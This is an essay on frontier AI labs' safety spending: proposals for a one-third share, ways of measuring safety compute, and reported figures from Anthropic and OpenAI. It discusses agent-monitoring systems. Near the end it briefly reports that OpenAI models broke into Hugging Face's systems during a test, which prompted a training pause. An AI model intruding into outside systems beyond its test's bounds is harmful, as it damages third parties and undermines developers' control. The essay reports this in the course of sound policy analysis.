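# How much of a frontier AI lab's effort should go to safety: evidence from hazardous industries, the economics of precaution, and how to check a commitment

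## The proposals for a fixed safety share

A fixed safety share is a rule that a stated fraction of the resources put into artificial intelligence (AI) must go to making it safe. The best-known proposal, from 2023, is that companies and governments should give at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) funding to safety and ethical use. Other proposals range from a fifth to a half, and some apply to computing power instead of money. The proposals mostly concern frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

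### What a frontier lab does with its resources

A lab's biggest expense is compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run its models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to compute for research and development, $2.7 billion to compute for answering customers' requests, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. Epoch AI based these figures on press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. But compute was also more than half of all costs at Minimax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares.

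Anthropic has grown a lot since then. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) used the company's filing for a share listing to report revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic still made an operating loss that quarter, partly because it had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. A company buying compute at those prices probably has few idle chips to give its safety researchers.

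Some of the compute runs models that answer questions, write code and do other paid work for customers. Some goes to capability research, work whose purpose or effect is to make models more able. Most of that research is trial and error. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models the company released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

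Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause serious harm, or to find out whether they would. A team might test whether a model deceives the people supervising it, or study its internal calculations to work out why it gave an answer. Safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests for signs of misuse, are a different kind of cost because they run alongside the model, and the lab pays for them for as long as the model is on sale.

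Safety research, capability research and customer service can all run on the same chips. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. An extra chip-hour for safety research therefore has to be taken from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay stronger models, while taking it from capability research does delay them. Staff time involves much the same choice, since someone who knows how to train a large model can usually also study how one goes wrong.

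A lab's safety share depends on which of these uses the total includes. Gan assumes, for a model, a lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety gets 5 percent of all compute at that lab but 9 percent of research compute. Raising it to a third of research compute would bring it to only 18 percent of all compute. Real labs differ from this example and from one another. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. None of these breakdowns lists safety separately.

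### Why a lab may spend too little on its own

Labs have business reasons to spend something on safety. Few customers want a model that leaks their data or makes things up, and a public scandal is expensive. The case for imposing a share is that these reasons alone lead labs to spend much less than everyone else would want.

The simplest argument is that most of the damage from a serious AI accident would fall on people who neither own the lab nor buy from it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a safety measure costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $20 billion to society. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, the measure saves its owners only $1 billion on average, so a lab that puts its owners' returns first won't buy it. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*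 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the one-third proposal, compares this with manufacturers releasing waste into rivers to cut costs. It also calls for developers to be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, which would move some of the cost back onto the lab.

Not every lab has to put its owners first. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This legal form allows directors to buy the $2 billion measure, but it doesn't specify how much they should spend or address competition from other labs.

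Competition is the next problem. A lab that moves compute from capability research to safety falls behind rivals that don't, and it may lose the customers and investors who pay for the safety work. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, describes something like this happening at Google, which he left in 2023. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, he recalls that Google had a big lead in chatbots but kept them in-house because it didn't want them to embarrass the company. Then OpenAI built on Google's published research, Microsoft got the result, and Google "couldn't help getting involved" in the race. This is one insider's recollection, but it suggests that concern for reputation can hold a company back while it has a comfortable lead, and may stop doing so once a rival catches up.

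Competitors can also copy a lab's findings. Epoch AI points out that if most research spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. Epoch AI is discussing capability research, which labs still fund because being first with a better model brings in revenue. Being first with a better way to detect deception brings in much less, and rivals can copy it just as easily. This copying benefits society, but it gives each lab a reason to let somebody else pay for the research.

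These arguments apply more strongly to some safety work than to others. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability, and a lab has a strong commercial reason to fund such research. The shortfall should therefore be worst in safety work that doesn't improve a product. The arguments give good reason to think that labs left alone will spend too little on safety, but they don't establish whether the safety share should be a third or a tenth.

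### The one-third proposal

The figure of a third comes from that 2023 paper, which 24 researchers published in late October, a week before the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain. The first author was Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and the others included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to set aside "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" for "ensuring safety and ethical use", an amount they describe as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities".

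They argue that the problem is urgent. AI companies are spending heavily on more powerful systems and far less on preventing harm, and they write that if someone built highly advanced autonomous AI today, nobody would know how to make it safe or how to test whether it was. They list six research problems, including overseeing systems that can exploit weaknesses in the oversight, understanding the inner workings of models, and detecting dangerous abilities early, and argue that more capable systems alone are unlikely to solve some of them. They then ask for a third, "given the stakes".

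The paper doesn't derive the one-third figure. It doesn't estimate what the six problems would cost to solve or how much harm another billion dollars would prevent. It cites pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as evidence that governance can reduce risk, but doesn't look at what those industries spend. The closest it comes to a justification is the comparison with capabilities, and the arithmetic is imprecise. If a third of the budget goes to safety and the rest to capabilities, safety gets half as much as capabilities. The two are equal only if another third goes to something else.

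None of this means a third is the wrong share. It was a round number in a short consensus paper, and people who want a field to change direction often pick round numbers. TIME reported at the time that the recommendations did "not break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. That is some evidence that specialists wanted more safety work, but not that a third is the right amount.

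A revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in *Science* in May 2024. It kept the one-third share and the comparison with capabilities, and added an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. The estimate supports the complaint that safety is a small part of the field, but a count of papers is weak evidence about spending and weaker evidence about companies' unpublished work. Jan Brauner, a co-author, made the same complaint in a University of Oxford release (2024), saying that the AI world was pushing capabilities further and further, "with safety and ethics as an afterthought".

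A press release from the publisher of *Science*, which appears in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, gives the proposed safety share as a third "of their budgets", leaving out "R&D". That is a much larger demand for a company with many paying customers. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025, a third of everything Anthropic spent would have been $3.2 billion. A third of its R&D spending would have been between $1.4 billion and $2.3 billion, depending on how much of the $2.9 billion for staff and other costs counted as research.

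"Safety and ethical use" is also a loose phrase. The six problems include reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect. This work is worthwhile, but a lab could do much of it without learning whether its next model will try to escape human control.

The proposals quickly drew objections. VentureBeat noted that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thought current risks did not call for such urgent measures, and anyone who agrees with him has little reason to want a one-third share for safety. Mukherjee reports in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* that some companies had already complained about disproportionate liability and the cost of complying with safety rules. Russell called such complaints ridiculous and said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do. His comparison is a fair criticism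 of the law in 2023, but it has no bearing on how large a safety budget should be.

### One to one, and a share of compute

Before the paper, Bengio and Hinton had reportedly wanted more. Hemmadi (2023) wrote in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* that the two had argued for a ratio as high as one to one, which would mean a safety share of 50 percent, but didn't say when or where. For Hinton, the most likely source is a tweet of 5 May 2023, quoted by Fortune (2023), in which he said that development should continue but that people should "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe". He also used the word "comparable" in a talk that appears in the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*. There he said, as a figure of speech, that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better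 for every one working out how to stop it from taking over. He added, "Maybe you want to be more balanced," which is much softer than calling for one to one.

Hinton later spoke specifically of compute, saying in the 2024 interview with BNN Bloomberg that companies should spend 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources on studying how AI might evade human control. In April 2025 he told CBS News that the figure should be "like a third" of their computing power. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying in the same interview that AI had developed even faster than he expected. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then and the AI Futures Project's proposal for minimum shares are also about compute. Customers use a large part of a lab's compute, so a third of the total is a bigger demand than a third of research compute.

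Hinton did not expect companies to do this voluntarily. He had little faith that any of them would put safety ahead of profit, and he told BNN Bloomberg that if one dropped out of the race "the others would keep going". But he wasn't sure they would object "if all of them had to do it", because the rule would be equally difficult for everyone. He thought such a rule might be feasible if governments enforced it.

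This is a sensible answer to the problem of competition, though it rests on a guess about how companies would react. It also leaves the other reasons for underspending in place. A lab under a universal rule still bears only part of the harm it might cause, so it still gains by complying as cheaply as it can, for instance by relabeling existing projects as safety work. The rule is also equally difficult for everyone only if everyone follows it, so each lab would want assurance that its rivals' third was really going to safety. Foreign labs make this harder, though Hinton expects governments to coordinate in the end, since none of them wants a superintelligence to take over.

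### The actual, the best and the verifiable share

Arguments about a third tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

A lab's current safety share is its safety spending divided by some stated total. Outsiders mostly don't know this share. When CBS News asked the labs in its story how much of their compute went to safety research, none gave a number.

The best share depends on how much harm the next dollar of safety work would prevent and on what that dollar would do elsewhere. The present share doesn't determine it, so even if Hinton is right that the balance is 99 to 1, the best share could be 10 percent or 60 percent.

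An outsider may be able to verify only part of what a lab spends on safety. A lab might spend 15 percent of its compute on safety but have records that would let an auditor confirm only 5 percent, because much of the work serves both safety and capability. If a regulator required that lab to spend a third, the regulator could not tell whether it had complied.

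## Deciding what counts as safety spending

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 40 to serve customers, 4 to run safeguards, 3 for narrow safety research (work that does little to make models more able) and 50 for capability research, and leaves 3 idle. Six of the 50 capability units go to training the model to behave well, for example to refuse a request for help with a poison. The lab could truthfully report a safety share of 3 percent, 5.7 percent or 23 percent, depending on which total it divides by and which work it counts as safety. Measuring dollars or people instead of compute would give different figures.

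### Money, compute or staff time

Money is the only unit that covers everything a lab pays for, from chips to security guards, and anyone comparing a lab with another industry will probably need it. But prices vary, as they do between Anthropic's short-term and long-term compute contracts, so safety's share of spending can change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. Suppose, using invented prices, that a safety team uses 10 of a lab's 100 chip-hours, and the accountants charge it a short-term price of $4 an hour while everyone else pays $2. Safety then accounts for 10 percent of the chip-hours but 18 percent of the compute bill. Pay in company shares causes a similar problem, because the cost of a researcher can rise with the share price.

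Compute avoids the price problem, and Anthropic uses it to report its allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But an old chip does less computation in an hour than a new one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs convert the hours on all their chips to a common measure, such as equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. Without this conversion, a lab could overstate safety's share of its compute by giving the safety team its oldest chips and reporting only the hours.

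A compute share also doesn't count researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that research needs both people to come up with ideas and compute to test them. Tadepalli borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If safety research worked the same way, a team with 20 percent of a lab's compute but only 5 percent of its researchers would make about 9 percent of the progress the whole lab could make if it worked only on safety. With 20 percent of both, the team would make 20 percent. Greenblatt's model describes capability progress, and the exponents for safety may differ. Still, a compute commitment will produce much less safety research if the lab doesn't also hire people to use the compute.

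Counting staff time would expose that lab, but it would miss one whose large safety team can't get any chips. AI agents also now do a growing part of the research labor, which Tadepalli counts but a headcount misses. Many people split their week between safety and product work, so the lab needs timesheets or has to guess. If a lab reports both compute and staff time, outsiders have a decent chance of spotting a gap in either.

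### The total

The lab with 100 units of compute uses 3 of them for narrow safety research, which is 3 percent of its total compute. Those 3 units are 5.7 percent of its research compute, which consists of 50 units for capability research and the 3 for safety.

The choice of total also matters as the lab grows. Suppose the lab buys 40 more units of compute and uses them all to serve customers. Safety's share of all compute falls to 2.1 percent (3/140), although the amounts used for safety and capability research haven't changed. Its share of research compute stays at 5.7 percent. That is a good reason to prefer a research total if the worry is that safety research will fall behind capability research. But the lab then has to separate research from everything else, and it can raise safety's reported share by classifying some capability research as customer service.

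A smaller problem with using all compute as the total is that it includes idle chips. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. A lab that is opening data centers quickly may have many idle chips, and its safety share will look low until it switches them on.

Statisticians have used a standard definition of research and development for more than half a century. The current edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), counts an activity as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic (planned, budgeted and recorded) and reproducible by others. Routine work doesn't qualify, so ordinary blood tests at a medical checkup aren't research, but a special program of blood tests for patients on a new drug is. Processing data isn't research unless it is part of a project to develop new ways of processing data.

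By the same reasoning, designing a better misuse classifier is research, but running it on customers' requests is not. This affects the calculation because whatever a lab counts as safety must also be in the total. The lab in the example has 3 units of narrow research, which are part of its 53 units of research compute, and 4 units of safeguards, which are not. If it counts both as safety, it must add the safeguards to the total, which gives 7/57, or 12 percent. Dividing by 53 instead would give 13 percent, and a lab with enough customers could use that method to get a figure above 100 percent.

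The OECD definition needs to be applied with some care at an AI lab. It requires a researcher's contribution, on the grounds that creativity takes human input. Read literally, that could exclude a project run entirely by AI agents, which would be a strange result for a lab that is automating its research. The OECD also concedes that nobody can say precisely where experimental development ends and routine preparation for production begins. It leaves the decision to "engineering judgement" and gives the example of a fighter-bomber whose expensive flight tests are partly development and partly preparation for production. The last weeks of work on a model before its release are probably a similar mixture.

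### The work that counts as safety

Alignment research aims to make models pursue what their developers intend, and interpretability research studies the calculations inside them. Almost everyone would count both as safety spending, but either can also advance capability, so a project's title isn't enough to classify it.

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone do things such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A test doesn't make the model safer unless the lab acts on the result, but a lab that doesn't test won't know when to act. It seems right to count all of these tests as safety work, but only some as safety *research*. Inventing a test for a danger that nobody has measured before is research, while running the same tests on every new model is more like a routine blood test. Some tests also help capability researchers, who can learn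 from a test of hacking skill how well the model writes code.

Safeguards prevent harm, but their cost rises with sales. A lab that doubles its traffic needs about twice as much compute to screen it, but learns nothing new about how to control a stronger model. A lab that counts safeguards and safety research together can therefore report a steady safety share while its research shrinks. Some classifications have no clear place for safeguards. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests sorting compute into AI research, safety research and service to customers, much as Gan does. A classifier that screens customers' requests could count as either safety research or service to customers. Dean and Larsen give safeguards their own line, which is better.

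Security spending is harder to classify. Protecting a model is safety work because a thief who copies it can remove its safeguards, but the model is also the company's most valuable property, and the company would guard it even if it were harmless. Training for good behavior also serves both purposes. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't insult them, and the training that achieves this overlaps with the training that makes it refuse to help a poisoner. In the example, this training takes 6 units, so counting it as safety adds twice as much to the total as all the narrow safety research.

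Policy staff are a mixture too. Some write the rules for when the lab must hold back a model, and others lobby against regulation. Both groups use hardly any compute, so their work barely registers when safety spending is measured as a share of compute.

### Three rules for joint costs

Security and training for good behavior are joint costs, meaning the same spending serves safety and some other purpose. A lab can count the whole cost as safety spending, count all of it only if safety is the main purpose and none otherwise, or count only the extra cost compared with a version that lacks the safety feature.

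Suppose the lab would have spent 4 of the 6 units of training for good behavior anyway, to get a polite model that follows instructions. The 3 units of narrow research and the 4 of safeguards count as safety under all three rules. Counting the whole cost of the training adds 6 units, which brings the safety share to 23 percent (13/57). The extra-cost rule adds 2, for a share of 16 percent (9/57). Under the main-purpose rule, the lab would probably have to say that the training is mainly for the product and add nothing, which leaves the share at 12 percent (7/57).

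The first rule is easy to apply but generous, and a lab could count the same dollar as both safety spending and product development. The second is also easy to apply, but the total depends on how the lab describes its own motives. The third comes closest to measuring what most people want to know, which is how much the lab gave up for safety, but it requires estimating what the lab would have spent on a model it never built.

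Environmental statisticians have had this problem for decades. Eurostat's *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017), the handbook for the European Union's figures, applies the main-purpose rule. It covers activities that "have as their main purpose the prevention, reduction and elimination of pollution" and of other damage to the environment. A sewage works counts, but a furnace that a factory buys to save fuel does not, even if it is cleaner than the old one.

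This works well for a filter on a chimney, which has no other use. It works less well when a company redesigns its whole process to produce less smoke, and Eurostat reports that companies have increasingly done this. European business statistics put the two kinds of investment under separate headings, which AllThatStats' *Environmental protection expenditure by environmental domains (NACE Rev. 2, B-E)*, a data aggregator's guide to the series, lists as equipment for pollution control and equipment linked to cleaner, or "integrated", technology.

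A misuse classifier is like the filter, and training for good behavior is like the redesigned process. If labs get better at building safety into the model itself, their easily counted safety spending may shrink while their models become safer. A lab with a huge classifier budget might just have a badly behaved model. So it makes sense to copy the European practice and report spending on classifiers and on training for good behavior on separate lines.

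The US Census Bureau used the extra-cost rule for redesigned processes. In its survey of pollution abatement costs, which it ran in most years from 1973 to 1994 and again for 1999 and 2005, it asked factories how much more they had spent than they would have on comparable equipment without the pollution controls. A factory manager could answer this fairly well while the dirtier equipment was still on sale. Once every manufacturer had switched to the cleaner design, the manager had to estimate what the dirtier equipment would have cost.

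AI labs have a similar difficulty, since a lab that always trains its models to behave well has no ordinary version to compare them with. But a lab is better placed than a factory because it can repeat part of the training on a small model without the safety examples and measure how much compute that saves. The result might not carry over exactly to the large model, but it would be much better than a manager's guess.

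The OECD's Frascati Manual recommends classifying research project by project, according to the expected use of the results, and splitting any project that falls into more than one category. It also calls for a record of each project's purpose and source of funds. A lab that records the purpose before work begins will find it harder to relabel a product feature as safety research at the end of the year.

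### Classing doubtful work as capability research

Two definitions from November 2026 treat joint costs more strictly. Both come from people who want to slow AI development by limiting the compute companies spend on capability research, so they worry a great deal about companies relabeling that research.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The limit should still do so when companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid it. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability. A definition that classed everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield want something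 narrower, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute on safety, and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information. But they would much rather class a harmless project as capability research than leave a capability project out. They suggest dropping the exemption for "narrow safety activities" if it makes the definition too hard to apply.

Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also improves safety. That covers running experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for either purpose. They put only research with minimal effects on capability in a separate category.

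Under either approach, the 6 units of training for good behavior would very likely still count as capability research, leaving the lab with 3 units of safety research out of 53. A regulator could be fairly confident that those 3 units really were safety research, which is a considerable advantage for anyone who has to judge a lab's claim.

However, both definitions are meant for a cap on capability research, and they don't work as well for a minimum on safety research. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a crisp definition, and there is some tension between "any" effect in one category and "minimal" effects in the other. An interpretability result that helps engineers find a fault in a training run could fit either category. They argue that the exact line isn't very important as long as nobody can use the exempt compute to advance capability by much. This is a good argument for a cap,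 because if an auditor moves all 3 units of safety research into the capability category, capability research only rises from 50 units to 53, or 6 percent. But the same change cuts the safety share from 5.7 percent to zero, so the exact line matters much more for a minimum.

Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which is sensible when the aim is to slow AI down. Using the same rule to measure safety spending would leave out theoretical research and most of what policy and security staff do.

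A strict definition could also distort the research itself. If a lab gets credit only for work that doesn't improve its models, it has a reason to move people away from work that improves both its models and their safety. Some of that work may be the most useful safety research, such as learning how to supervise a model on tasks that people can't easily check. Moving people away from it would raise the lab's safety share but might make its models less safe.

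Compute that doesn't go to capability research doesn't necessarily go to safety. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* gives two sample disclosures, with illustrative figures, for the same company before and after a cut in capability research. Capability research falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent, and the safety research category rises from 4 percent to 11 percent. As a share of research compute, safety rises from 6 percent to 37 percent, which exceeds the share in the one-third proposal. But most of the compute released by the cut goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. Safety can therefore pass a third of research compute mainly because capability research shrank. Dean and Larsen may want exactly that, but it would disappoint anyone hoping for a large safety program.

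### Safety scores that follow ability

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a safety project also makes models more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, took benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that the field regarded as measures of safety and checked how closely the scores followed general ability across dozens of models. Many followed it closely, and they also followed the amount of compute used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its better safety scores as the result of safety work, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. They proposed reserving the term "AI safety" for research goals that experiments can separate from general gains in ability.

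A safety score that rises with a model's general ability can still reflect a real benefit, since people who rely on a model are better off if it makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But the lab would have built the more able model anyway, so it shouldn't count the cost of building it as safety spending.

The study is from 2024, and models have changed so much since then that a lab should repeat the comparison before relying on its result for any particular benchmark. The method is still good, and a lab could adapt it to a single project by applying the extra-cost rule to results instead of spending. Suppose a model's score on a deception test improves by 10 points after a project, and models of the same ability typically improve by 8 points without it. The lab would credit the project with 2 points.

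A project's results can't be the only test, because many honest safety projects will fail and improve no score. Their cost is still safety spending. The OECD counts research with negative results for the same reason. So a lab should classify a project by its purpose when it starts, and use the results later to check whether projects in the safety category repeatedly turn out to be capability research.

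### From shares to mark-ups

The table gives the three figures for the lab with 100 units, each also expressed as a mark-up, which is safety spending divided by all other spending in the same total. The last column shows how many units the lab would have to move into safety from elsewhere in that total for safety to make up a third of it.

| What the lab counts as safety | Total | Safety share | Mark-up | Units to move to reach a third |
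|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow research (3) | All compute (100) | 3% | 3.1% | 30.3 |
| Narrow research (3) | Research compute (53) | 5.7% | 6% | 14.7 |
| Narrow research, safeguards and training for good behavior (13) | Research compute and safeguards (57) | 23% | 30% | 6 |

The last column matters most to a negotiator. A rule that says "a third for safety" and leaves the definitions to the lab could require 30 units from it or 6, and the lab would probably choose the most generous definition, which requires 6. It could then supply those 6 units by running more classifiers, without doing any more safety research.

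A mark-up equals the share divided by one minus the share, so a share of one third is a mark-up of 50 percent (1/3 ÷ 2/3 = 1/2). Conversely, a share equals the mark-up divided by one plus the mark-up, so a mark-up of 20 percent is a share of 16.7 percent. At 3 percent the two are nearly the same and confusing them matters little, but a 50 percent share is a 100 percent mark-up.

A one-to-one ratio needs the same care. If the lab in the example split its 53 units of research compute equally between safety and capability, safety would get 26.5 units, less than a third of the lab's total compute.

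## What frontier labs spend on safety now

Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. This is the most direct public figure for how much of a frontier lab's effort goes to safety. OpenAI has published the cost of one safeguard, and outsiders have counted papers and graded companies.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

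Anthropic published its estimate in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. It was one of Anthropic's three measurements of what happens inside a lab, along with how much AI research its own model, Claude, was doing and how well the company supervised its AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Before Anthropic published these measurements, outsiders had no way to check how much a frontier lab put into safety research, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026).

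IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, says the estimate excluded work that improved both capability and safety, as well as the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers. So the 6 percent is roughly narrow safety research divided by research compute. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative, which seems fair given what it leaves out. In the hypothetical lab with 100 units of compute, adding safeguards and training for good behavior raised the safety share from 5.7 percent to 23 percent. Anthropic's share might not rise nearly as much, but the excluded work could easily be larger than the work it counted. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, which uses made-up percentages, classifiers use 4 percent of all compute, the same as research with minimal effects on capability. At a lab like that, counting the classifiers would raise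 the safety share from 6 percent to 11 percent (8/72).

Anthropic apparently sorted its computing jobs with an automated classifier. According to Park, an outside check would need published definitions of the categories and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample of jobs. Both matter because small errors would greatly change the reported share. If the classifier found all the safety work but also labeled 3 percent of the capability work as safety, a reported safety share of 6 percent would mean a true share of about 3 percent.

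Errors in classifying compute as safety or capability work are most likely in experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 12.3 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with about a tenth at OpenAI. Those runs are easy to classify as capability work. Experiments take up much of the rest, and there a study of why a model misbehaves can look a lot like ordinary debugging. If Anthropic resembles these three companies, most of its research compute goes to work that is harder to classify.

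Anthropic also gave a second figure: safety's share of AI-led research and development compute was about 12 percent. This isn't a higher estimate of the same share, because it is a percentage of a smaller total. Safety's share was higher in AI-led work, so it must have been less than 6 percent of the remaining research compute. Perhaps large training runs, which are mostly capability work, fall outside the AI-led category, though that is a guess.

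### What one week can show

Safety's share of a lab's research compute in any one week depends on what the lab is training. Suppose a lab has the same amount of research compute all year and spends 10 percent of the year's total on one final training run, which takes three months. The run then uses 40 percent of research compute during those months. If safety always gets one fifteenth of what the run leaves, its share is 4 percent during the run and 6.7 percent for the rest of the year. A figure from either period would therefore differ from the year's average of 6 percent.

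One week of data also can't show whether the share is rising or falling. A year earlier, it could have been 2 percent or 10 percent. Anthropic calls its figures a snapshot and expects them to shift if the labs coordinate a slowdown. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, each covering the whole period since the last one, which would deal with both problems.

IT之家 also reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't reflect all of the company's safety effort. This is true, but compute is such a big part of the budget that spending on safety staff can't make up for a very low compute share. Suppose that 6 percent of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, or about $250 million, went to safety, and that half of the $2.9 billion it spent on staff and other costs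 paid for researchers. Both assumptions are rough, since the 6 percent comes from a different year and the half is a guess. Safety would then get 11 percent of research spending if a quarter of the researchers worked on it, and 31 percent if all of them did. On these numbers, a lab can't bring safety to a third of its research spending through staffing alone and would also have to move compute to safety.

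### The filing for a share listing

A company selling shares to the public has to publish detailed accounts, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, might be expected to include a safety budget. Its cover says that a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the directors. This affects who decides how much to spend, but doesn't show how much the company spends on safety.

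*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, lists ten main findings. They include the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand, but none gives a safety budget. This suggests the filing has no prominent safety figure, though there could be one in the notes. US accounting rules require companies to report total research and development expense but not to separate safety from capability, so any such figure would be voluntary.

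Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the filing might understate what the company does for safety, since it is written for investors, who may not like to read about such sacrifices. The $131 billion is more informative, because a company with that much money is unlikely to be limiting safety research to save $250 million a year. A shortage of chips, or of people who know how to use them, is more likely to be the limit.

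### Customers and everything else

Converting a share of research compute into a share of all compute requires knowing how much compute goes to customers. Epoch AI has published breakdowns for three companies, in millions of dollars.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Customers' share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 40% |
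| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 5% |

The figures for Anthropic are the least certain. Epoch AI started from a press report that the company had a 40 percent gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, and assumed the other 60 percent of revenue paid for compute to serve customers. If some of that money paid for other things, such as support staff, then customers used less than 40 percent of Anthropic's compute.

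If research gets 60 percent of all compute, as it did in 2025, then 6 percent of research compute is 3.6 percent of the total. Customers seem to have used a smaller share in 2026, at most 27 percent in the first half of the year by the estimate Gan cites. If research took the other 73 percent, the safety share would be 4.4 percent of all compute. Both calculations combine the 6 percent figure, which covers one week, with figures for much longer periods, but about 4 percent is probably close enough for a negotiation. Anthropic would have to multiply its narrow safety research by more than five to reach a third of research compute, and by about eight to reach a third of all compute.

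At Z.ai the two demands were almost the same in early 2025, because customers used so little of its compute. They are likely to differ more as a company's sales grow. A regulator that sets a minimum share of all compute would therefore require more safety research per unit of capability research from a lab with many customers than from a new lab with few.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covered (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for the extra compute.

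Monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, so it accounts for 17 percent of the new total for that work. Its share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much of the company's work the system covers. Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute before it introduced the system. If the system covers 10 of them, it adds 2 units, or 2 percent of the new total. If it covers 50, it adds 10 units, or 9 percent. Monitoring would take 17 percent of the company's compute only if the system covered everything. The 20 percent overhead is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute for safety.

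OpenAI's 17 percent is for a safeguard, while Anthropic's 6 percent is for research and excludes safety classifiers, so the figures don't show that OpenAI does more for safety. Anthropic monitors its own agents too. IT之家 reports that one system checks agents' actions before they happen and blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. IT之家 doesn't report how much compute either system uses, so Anthropic's monitoring can't be compared with OpenAI's 20 percent.

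OpenAI also delayed training for safety reasons. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that the company couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk, a threshold in its own safety policy. OpenAI stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results its developers want. During the two-week pause, staff strengthened the company's research systems and tested them by attacking them. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when Constantin wrote.

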